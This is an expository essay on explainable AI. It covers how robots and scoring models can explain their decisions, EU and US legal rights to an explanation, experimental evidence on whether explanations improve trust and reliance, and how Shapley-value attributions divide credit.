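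An inspector can also ask why the robot hasn't done something, such as why it can't go to point X. The explaining program passes the instruction to the deciding program as a dry run, identifies what blocks it, and reports that X is closer to a drum than the rules allow. Inspectors could test every safety rule this way, in simulation, before the robot enters the store. The city's certifier could likewise ask the delivery robot why it can't cross on a red light. A dry run shows that the robot will refuse an instruction it recognises as unsafe, but not that it will recognise the danger on the street. If the map puts a drum in the wrong place, the robot may drive into the drum even though its explanation for the route is logical.

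The written plans also let engineers check mathematically what the deciding program will do. But the design does not explain errors by a learned component, such as vision software that mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system they proposed, which they describe as a vision.

Winikoff deals with this by giving each component its own recorder and explaining program, with a single interface so that the user doesn't need to know how the robot is divided up. In his example, an investigator asks a driverless car why it didn't stop for a pedestrian. The car replies that another car was close behind and that it had no alternative manoeuvre. The investigator asks about the second part of the answer and eventually learns that the vision software had not classified the pedestrian as human because of the packages they were carrying.

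This suits the delivery robot better, since many of its odd stops probably start in its vision software. It also creates new work, because when several components contribute to one decision, the interface has to select which one to query. Answering "why didn't you turn left?" requires a record of the options the robot rejected, or a way to rerun the decision. Someone must also protect the recorders from tampering, particularly when the company that holds them may be sued. A separate program that explains a neural network is itself a post-hoc method, so its answers need the same paired tests as the staff's answers.

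Letting the robot read answers directly from its accident recorder would be simpler. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues list this as a benefit of their black box, but note that it conflicts with their rule that data should flow only from the robot into the recorder. The rule keeps the recorder from affecting the robot's behaviour. The delivery robot could avoid the conflict by keeping a second copy of the recent data for answering questions.

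### Use in industry

There is little public evidence that manufacturers write or test requirements in this way. Winfield and colleagues use two fictional examples, the teddy bear and the hospital cleaner, to show how IEEE 7001 works. Winikoff and colleagues developed a more detailed scoresheet for explainability and applied it to six existing systems, but report that nobody outside their team had used it. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, a laboratory study, used IEEE 7001 to design a robot's gestures and the signs around it. This shows that people can build something from the standard, but not that any company has sold a robot that meets it.

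Winfield and colleagues said one sign of success would be a family of more precise standards for particular fields, such as autonomous vehicles and healthcare. The working group behind IEEE 7001 lists no active projects. Other groups could be writing such standards, and companies may be using the levels internally without publishing their assessments.

The technology is also some way short of the upper levels. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviews systems that explain themselves, using its own scale, also from 0 to 5. At level 2, a system notices when its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. At level 5, it can explain everything it has done, will do or might do, to every relevant group. None of the systems that researchers have built got past level 2.

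The specification for the delivery robot needs less than that. Its signal has three messages, its staff ask about one kind of event, and the rest is logging and paperwork that other industries already manage. Testing is the expensive part, because it requires several hundred volunteers, staged collisions and outside investigators. A maker has little commercial reason to pay for these tests unless a customer, a city or the law requires them before the robots can be used.

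## What the law requires to be explained, and to whom

Fewer people have a legal right to an explanation than the moral arguments would support. In Europe and the United States, the law mainly protects people subject to an organisation's decisions, such as someone refused a loan. The EU's AI Act also requires the developers of some systems to provide information to the organisations and staff who use them. That information may help an operator overrule a bad output, but the person affected by the output has no right to receive it.

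### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes on its own and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

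Under Articles 13 to 15, the organisation must also give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant reasons for a particular decision or only a general description of the system. The regulation mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision" only in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself.

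In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to decide whose decision counted, the agency's or the lender's. The lender had refused a man credit because of his SCHUFA score. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the man asked the agency to explain how it had calculated the score and to erase data about him. SCHUFA could argue that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision.

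According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise both companies might avoid having to explain anything, because the lender would not know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency would not have made a decision. Having a person approve each refusal does not remove the duty to explain if that person nearly always follows the score. The ruling left open how much the agency has to explain.

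### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The CJEU answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An operator refused the contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell CK more than it already had because the logic was a trade secret.

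The information the agency had given CK was of little use. The agency said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her indicated very good credit, although the operator had turned her down for bad credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the GDPR, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went back to court. An expert appointed by the new court said that she needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year.

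The CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data the agency used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. The purpose is to let the person contest the decision, and few people could do that with an algorithm. The agency must provide this explanation even if its calculations are complicated.

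The court suggested that it could be enough to give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Suppose a lender starts every applicant at 50 points, adds 4 for each full year at their current address, subtracts 15 for each missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 60. An applicant with three years at the address and one missed payment gets 50 + 12 − 15 = 47 points and is refused. The lender could explain that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed no payments (62 points) or had lived at the address for seven years (63 points). The applicant can use this to dispute the missed payment without seeing the formula.

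The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is clear but false. If the Vienna court confirmed that the score Dun & Bradstreet sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal, the company also had to explain why. But CK did not get everything the expert thought she needed to check the agency's account. She has a separate right to see her own data and check it, so she could find a wrong address but not a misleading description of the formula.

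The CJEU held that the GDPR protects trade secrets but does not let a company use them to refuse all information. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. This review also lets someone with expertise and a duty of confidentiality compare the explanation with the real method. Austrian law normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

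### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. If a company builds a scoring model for a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but a bank that builds and uses its own model is both.

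Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous. "Where applicable", they must also describe any features that help explain an output. The article does not require an interpretable model or an explanation of every output.

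Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The article doesn't give a loan applicant the right to demand any of this from the bank.

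Article 86 of the AI Act (current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*) gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. That annex lists sensitive uses, including hiring and creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

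Unlike the GDPR right, the Article 86 right can apply even when a decision is not fully automated. If a loan officer seriously considers a score along with other evidence, and sometimes rejects it, the decision falls outside Article 22, but the bank could still owe an explanation under Article 86. That explanation can be less detailed, because the bank has to say what part the score played in the decision, but not necessarily how the model produced it.

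Article 86 has three exceptions. It does not cover critical infrastructure (point 2 of Annex III), other EU or national laws may restrict it, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first when both could apply. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, welcomes the right but argues that it may have limited practical effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. That criticism seems fair for fully automated decisions, but it has less force where a person decides with AI's help, which is how many organisations use it.

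### Which dates moved

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duties that follow, including those in Articles 13 and 14. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

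The right to an explanation under Article 86 is formally in force. The article is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, every provision without a special date has applied since 2 August 2026. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), published before the change, gives the same date.

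Article 86 probably has no practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), the rule that makes the uses in Annex III high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that Article 86 already applies because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list exists. But the text requires the system to be both high-risk and listed, so the first reading is stronger, though only the CJEU can settle the question.

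The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this exempts a private bank's old scoring system from Article 86 unless its design changes significantly. The GDPR right has no such exemption. The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

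### Refused credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but lenders there have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty is the same whether a person, a simple points system or a neural network made the decision.

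Regulation B rules out reasons such as "you did not reach the qualifying score" or "internal policy". The official commentary adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. It also gives acceptable ways to choose them, such as comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed.

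Suppose that in the earlier example those people gained an average of 16 points for time at their address and lost an average of 5 for missed payments. The refused applicant gained 12 for the address, 4 below average, and lost 15 for the missed payment, 10 below average. The notice would list the missed payment first and length of residence second. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The counterfactual explanation that the CJEU suggested would show the applicant that seven years at the address would have secured the loan, but this notice would not.

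Lenders' duty to give specific reasons remains in force, although the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of its main enforcers, cut back its enforcement sharply in 2025. Bank regulators and the Federal Trade Commission also enforce the act, and applicants can sue for damages. In a 2022 circular, the bureau told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons, but the duty itself comes from the statute and the regulation.

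A few states require explanations for decisions outside credit. Minnesota's privacy act, in force since July 2025, covers automated profiling that contributes to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as a refusal of housing. People can question the result, learn the reason for it and, where feasible, find out what they could have done to get a different result. If the data were wrong, they can have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered. These rights resemble the European one, but the act exempts banks and credit unions, so it helps few people who are refused loans.

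California's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, but businesses don't have to explain the logic and outcome of significant decisions until January 2027. Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell workers and job applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, but this notice doesn't explain why an applicant was rejected.

### A loan, a pipe and a robot

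People who are refused a loan have the best protection. In the EU, they can already demand an explanation from the bank if the refusal was automated, and from the credit agency too if the bank drew strongly on the agency's score. AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness is also a high-risk use, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, so Article 86 should eventually cover refusals in which a loan officer had real influence.

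The resident whose water main is four hundredth on the utility's list has a much weaker claim to an explanation. The GDPR right does not apply, because the model evaluates pipes rather than people and engineers make the final decision. The AI Act may not cover the model either. AI used in water supply is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would also require that a government has designated the utility as a critical entity.

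The draft is hard to apply to pipe rankings. It classifies systems that detect worn parts in need of replacement as safety components if neglecting the maintenance could directly lead to physical harm. Yet it lists predictive maintenance of roads and gas pipelines as examples that are not high-risk, because the system used for roads is only one of several precautions and the pipelines have independent safety systems. A utility that also inspects its mains and listens for leaks could argue that its model is likewise only one precaution, but this argument is weaker for a utility that does little beyond following the ranking.

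Whether or not the model is high-risk, the resident has no right under the Act to know why the street was left out. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and it excludes critical infrastructure, the category this model would fall under if it were high-risk. The utility's engineers could get instructions and accuracy figures from an outside developer, but the resident could not use the Act to get an explanation. If the utility is public, freedom-of-information laws might produce some documents, but a spreadsheet of rankings would not explain the decision.

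The pedestrian who meets the delivery robot has no right to an explanation either. The robot's cameras may record people, but stopping in front of someone for three seconds has no legal or similarly significant effect on them. Article 86 covers only the uses in Annex III, not AI that is high-risk because it forms part of a product. The Omnibus also moved machinery, which would probably include the robot, out of the AI Act's direct duties and into the EU's machinery law. The Commission must write equivalent requirements for high-risk AI in machines, to apply by August 2028. These must reflect the relevant parts of the section containing Articles 13 and 14, which may give the operator and its remote staff better information, but they don't have to reflect Article 86.

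| | Affected person, EU | Operators and staff, EU | Affected person, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused loan | Applicant: the procedure and principles used, if the decision was automated; later, the AI's role where a person decided | Bank: instructions, limits and means of oversight, from December 2027 | Applicant: the specific principal reasons |
| Pipe ranking | Resident: no explanation under the GDPR or AI Act | Utility: the same information as the bank, if the model is high-risk | Resident: no explanation under credit or automated-decision laws |
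| Delivery robot | Pedestrian: no explanation under the GDPR or AI Act | Operator: similar information under machinery law by August 2028, if the AI is high-risk | Pedestrian: no explanation under credit or automated-decision laws |

An injured pedestrian may be able to obtain the robot's records through a liability lawsuit. Otherwise, the pedestrian depends on the maker's goodwill or on a city that requires the robot to give a signal as a permit condition. The legal duty to explain the robot's behavior to the person in front of it is among the weakest, although the moral case for explaining a machine's behavior was strongest for the robot.

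### Can engineers build to these duties?

Engineers can reasonably complain that they cannot test requirements like "meaningful", "clear" and "sufficiently transparent". The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to answer a request, but neither it nor the AI Act specifies what share of people must understand the answer or how often it may be wrong. A developer could spend a lot on an explanation tool and learn only in court that it was inadequate.

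Lawmakers usually reply that broad wording lasts longer than technical detail, and that courts and standards can supply the detail. The CJEU supplied some in Dun & Bradstreet. Developers of credit software now know that a well-chosen counterfactual may be a sufficient explanation, but that sending the formula alone is not. However, the dispute was over a €10 phone contract, and the CJEU ruled more than five years after the Austrian court decided in CK's favour. Courts also rule one case at a time, and few rulings concern the systems that engineers build.

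Standards have also been late, which the Omnibus gives as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding and cover only which systems are high-risk. They leave guidance on meeting the requirements, including those in Articles 13 and 14, to later documents.

Regulation B shows that a legal duty to explain can be precise enough to implement in software. That precision also lets a lender comply with a phrase that leaves the applicant unsure what to change. A lender that wanted to do better could test its explanations as the city would test the robot's signal. It could give them to a few hundred refused applicants and count how many can identify an error planted in their data. Neither legal system requires this test, but it would measure whether people can use an explanation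 to contest a decision, which is the purpose the CJEU gave for the right to an explanation.

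## Do explanations lead people to trust the right systems?

On average, explanations lead people to trust AI systems slightly more and to make slightly better decisions with them. Much of the improvement seems to come from people accepting more of the systems' advice, whether it is right or wrong. Explanations that contain something easy to check do more to help people catch a system's mistakes.

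Studies of explanations measure the trust people report, their reliance on the AI's advice, and how often their final decision is right, but they often conflate these outcomes. Researchers need to count reliance on correct advice separately from reliance on incorrect advice, which Raees and Papangelis call over-reliance.

For yes-or-no decisions, a simple formula connects reliance with decision quality. Suppose the system is right in a share *a* of cases, and people follow a share *x* of its correct advice and override a share *y* of its wrong advice. The share of decisions they get right is

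*q* = *ax* + (1 − *a*)*y*

If the system is usually right, an explanation that makes people more compliant can raise *q* even though they catch fewer of its errors.

### Reported trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust. A correlation of 1 would mean that trust rose in perfect step with explainability, and 0 would mean no such pattern. Explainability is associated with under 4 per cent of the variation in trust, which is the square of the correlation. Atf and Lewis call the relationship moderate in their abstract, but on the scale they give later, a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3 is weak.

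The average is also a poor guide to any particular system. Atf and Lewis estimate that about 78 per cent of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences rather than chance. They say they excluded qualitative studies that gave no statistics, but they describe 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. It is unclear how they obtained correlations from these.

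*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) describes a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust and use AI if they found its results explainable. This correlation doesn't show that explanations cause trust, because physicians who already trusted AI may have been more willing to call its results explainable.

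### Decision quality

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people classified cases with known correct answers. Adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.16). AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help.

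A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points in an experiment on used-car prices. With that spread, an improvement of 0.09 standard deviations is about one more correct decision per hundred, and 0.52 is about six more. Most of those six probably come from the AI's advice itself, since explanations add so little to it.

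Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was not statistically significant. When Haag left out only the high-risk studies, the gain was 0.07, with an interval that just included zero.

The type of explanation made no clear difference either. Feature attributions improved performance by 0.11 and explanations using similar examples by 0.07, while counterfactuals reduced it by 0.02, but these differences could also be due to chance. The result doesn't count against the Court of Justice's suggestion that a counterfactual could be enough for someone refused credit, because that person needs to contest a decision and Haag's participants were making one.

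### Following good and bad advice

Mishra's team recruited 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars but were not professional dealers. Each participant saw 16 advertisements with photographs, technical details and a price, and judged whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already decided the right answers. An AI system gave advice that was right for 75 per cent of the cars. One group of 60 saw only the system's overall verdict. A second group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, a third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

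The group shown the fullest display made the right decision 66.9 per cent of the time, compared with 61.8 per cent for the group shown only the verdict. The first group followed more of the correct advice (77 per cent versus 68), but also more of the wrong advice (65 per cent versus 56). The gap between the two rates, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, was almost the same in both groups, at 13 points with the fullest display and 12 with only the verdict.

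Explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from about 70 to 75 per cent. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40 to 38 per cent, a difference that could be chance. Separate verdicts led participants to follow more correct advice by a similar amount, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 42 to 36 per cent.

Participants were more willing to accept the advice when the separate verdicts agreed, but disagreement made no difference. Mishra and colleagues had expected the verdicts to help most when they disagreed, by warning participants to look more closely. They had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often in both cases, so agreement was not a sign of accuracy. Outside the laboratory, agreement between two sources often is such a sign, so the participants' instinct was reasonable even though it misled them here.

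Every group would have done better by accepting all the AI's advice, which was right 75 per cent of the time. When participants overrode the AI, they were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. More compliance therefore looks like an improvement if all mistakes are equally harmful. Participants shown the fullest display accepted about seven more pieces of correct advice per hundred decisions than those shown only the verdict, but caught two fewer errors. If missing an error is more than about three and a half times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the fullest display does more harm than good. A water utility could easily be in that position, since digging up a sound main wastes money, but leaving a failing one beside a hospital may flood the building.

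### Explanations people can check

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations with links to sources. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw answers from an invented language model called Theta, but were not told that only half were correct. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The paragraphs gave reasons to believe the answer, but did not necessarily reflect how a model had reached it.

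The last column of the table is calculated for a hypothetical case in which Theta is right 90 per cent of the time, assuming that people would treat right and wrong answers just as they did in the experiment.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' own accuracy | Accuracy if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
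| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Without supporting material, participants agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because Kim's team had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a designer would want. But with a much more accurate model, leaving out the explanations would probably make people's decisions worse overall, as the last column shows.

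The sources in this experiment were real and relevant, which is not always true of links that language models supply. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link answered correctly 37 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for those who had links but did not open any. The people who opened links may already have been more careful, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

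Some of the explanations for wrong answers also contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 70 per cent of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so other features of those questions may account for part of the difference.

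According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), five earlier studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem without it. Comparing 213 million with 430 million is easy, but nobody can quickly verify that a pipe's age contributed 60 per cent of its risk score. Designers of the pipe model would probably help users more by linking each reason to the inspection record or soil map behind it than by refining the percentages.

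Researchers have also tried to make people think before they accept advice, for instance by hiding it until they have given their own answer. In single decisions, this "cognitive forcing" reduced automatic acceptance more reliably than explanations did. But *AI Watchdog* also mentions an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs failed to reduce bias when people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that forcing often makes a system less pleasant and harder to use. The utility could still ask its engineers to write down their own view of a main before they see its rank, since they have days to decide. The delivery robot's remote staff do not have time for this because they have several machines to watch.

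### Robots and driverless cars

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a car drives well but gives bad explanations. They showed 232 people simulated videos of an automated car in everyday and dangerous situations. Each participant watched nine situations, three times each, with the same driving but a different explanation each time. In one situation, the car braked for a pedestrian. It gave that reason in the accurate version, said it was braking for a cyclist in another, and in the worst version also said it was merging right when it was slowing down.

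| | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |

Confidence in the same driving was almost 50% lower with the worst explanations than with the accurate ones. Kaufman and colleagues found this surprising, but losing some confidence is sensible. When a car labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, a passenger can't tell whether its vision software made the mistake or the car only displayed the wrong message. If the vision software was wrong, it might make a worse mistake at the next junction.

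The size of the effect is less certain. Participants could compare the three versions directly, which probably drew their attention to the errors. They were mostly young, with an average age of 24, and they rated videos without being in any danger themselves. Every version included explanations, so the experiment shows that wrong explanations do worse than accurate ones, but not that accurate ones do better than none. The result is still a reason to test the delivery robot's explaining software as carefully as its brakes, because an error in either could make people treat the robot as unsafe.

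*When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a situation closer to Winikoff's example of a rescuer who receives a puzzling instruction. Its 38 participants played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by about the same amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better over time if the robot had explained. This supports Winikoff's claim that explanations help people deal with surprising decisions, though the benefit came only after the initial loss of trust. The better recovery would be a benefit only if the robot had been right to refuse.

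People sometimes keep trusting a robot they have reason to doubt. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants tended to believe a household healthcare robot when it contradicted what a person remembered. Many were still likely to follow its recommendation when they suspected that it had malfunctioned or that someone had interfered with it. This happened whether the robot's communication was low or high in transparency, so telling people more about a machine does not always make them more cautious.

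### Do these results apply to engineers and certifiers?

Most participants in these experiments had no special training, and experience seems to matter. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the AI was wrong and gave a written explanation, people with no experience of AI switched to its answer 73 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for people who had used AI before. When the explanation was a bar chart, the experienced group switched to the wrong answer 59 per cent of the time, so its advantage depended on the format.

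Studies of doctors provide better evidence about how trained professionals respond to explanations. Rosenbacke reviewed ten studies of practising clinicians and found that explanations increased trust in five, had no significant effect in three and had mixed effects in two. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. In one of the studies, 223 physicians received advice on chest X-rays, some of which had marks showing what the advice was based on. Emergency and internal medicine doctors diagnosed more accurately with the marks, while radiologists showed no clear gain, presumably because they already knew where to look.

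Expertise did not reliably protect clinicians from overreliance. In another of the studies, 41 medical practitioners were more inclined to accept an AI's recommendations when it explained them, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. In earlier interviews by the same team, some clinicians skipped explanations that seemed redundant or slowed them down, and others used them to confirm what they already thought. A utility engineer with a budget deadline could also skip explanations or use them only to confirm an existing view.

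Like the participants in the experiments, the engineer accepts or rejects a machine's advice on one case after another. However, Haag's analysis leaves out ranking tasks, and the pipe model produces a ranking. Mishra's participants finished in about 17 minutes, and Kim's never learned which of their answers were right. An engineer who uses the same model for years can send someone to inspect a doubtful main and will hear about the bursts. That feedback could teach the engineer where the model goes wrong, or a long run of good results could make the engineer stop checking. Such short experiments can't show which is more likely.

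These experiments are even less informative about certifiers, who decide whether a whole system is fit for use rather than whether to accept a single output. Certifiers also have weeks to decide and can demand more tests. To measure how explanations affect their decisions, researchers could give certifiers files on several robots, some with a hidden defect, and include explanations of the robots' decisions in half the files. They could then compare how many defective robots the certifiers approve with and without explanations.

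### Should engineers aim for trust at all?

In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) argue that engineers should prioritize making a system trustworthy over making people trust it. They define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. Working properly can involve more than meeting the written requirements. For example, a hiring system has to be fair even if nobody listed fairness as a requirement.

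Kästner and colleagues' argument is partly practical. Engineers have a good deal of control over how well a system works, but people's trust also depends on advertising, their friends' opinions and their past experience with similar products. The argument is also moral. A bad system that people trust can do enormous damage, as when a judge in their imagined example relies on racist software to assess defendants. They add that trust in a system that works is more likely to last, since the system will disappoint people less often.

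A trustworthy system does no good if nobody uses it, as partly happened in the paper mills whose operators rejected automatic controllers. Kästner and colleagues agree that systems should ideally be both trustworthy and trusted, and they call for research on how to achieve this. But they argue that trustworthiness should come first. That seems right for engineers, because persuading people to use a system is worthwhile only once it works.

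They think explanations can contribute to trustworthiness by giving people grounds for believing that a system works, whether or not this changes how people feel about it. The same cancer-detection software could be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist friend who knows nothing about how it works. But the oncologist could also get good grounds from a well-run trial, so the argument does not favour explanations over test results. And an explanation gives such grounds only if the person can use it to tell a working system from a faulty one, which the car buyers in Mishra's experiment mostly could not do.

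If the aim is trustworthiness, a good explanation should sometimes lower trust. Kästner and colleagues point out that an explanation may do so by revealing a problem. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues, who similarly say that interpretable models may create distrust and "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them". Suppose an explanation shows that the pipe model ranked a main low because residents had reported few leaks, and the engineer knows that people in that district have given up reporting them. The engineer should then trust the model less there. This explanation would count as a failure on a questionnaire about trust, and a maker who kept only the explanations that raised trust would discard it.

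The utility could instead test whether explanations help its engineers tell good recommendations from bad ones. It could plant errors, such as the wrong material or a missing repair, in the records of some mains in a set and have the model rank the whole set. Only half the engineers would see explanations. The explanations would pass if they widened the gap between the share of sound recommendations that engineers accepted and the share of faulty ones they accepted, even if the engineers who saw them reported less trust in the model.

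## Are explanations true to the system, and should engineers use only models they can read?

An explanation can help an engineer tell a sound recommendation from a faulty one only if it is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what produced the recommendation. Many explanations of opaque models are only partly faithful. Feature attributions depend on conventions that most users never see, and the reasons language models write often omit something that changed the answer. When the data is a table of records, as it is at the water utility, engineers can often avoid this problem by using a model they can read. They usually can't do this for photographs or language, but they can sometimes make the last step of the decision readable.

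### Dividing the credit for a pipe's score

Many feature attributions use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. Suppose the utility's model gives one main a risk score of 60 out of 100, and consider only two inputs, the main's age and its soil. The score would be 10 with neither input, 30 with age alone, and 20 with soil alone. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one raises the score.

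| Order | Rise when age is added | Rise when soil is added |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 10 to 30: 20 points | 30 to 60: 30 points |
| Soil first | 20 to 60: 40 points | 10 to 20: 10 points |
| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

Age gets 30 points and soil 20, which add up to the rise of 50. For a model with *n* inputs, the credit for input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

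The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the score from those inputs alone. The utility's seven inputs form 128 sets, but a hundred inputs would form about 10³⁰, so software has to estimate the credits or use shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

The exact total makes the division look more definite than it is. Age alone adds 20 points and soil alone adds 10. The remaining 20 points appear only when the model has both, perhaps because clay does more damage to old iron than to new. Shapley's method gives half of this joint effect to each input. The equal split is a reasonable convention, since neither input could have produced the effect alone, but no fact about the main or the model requires it.

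The credits also don't predict what would happen if one input changed, though an engineer might read them that way. Removing age would lower the score from 60 to 20, a drop of 40 points rather than the 30 credited to age, and removing soil would lower it by 30 points rather than the 20 credited to soil.

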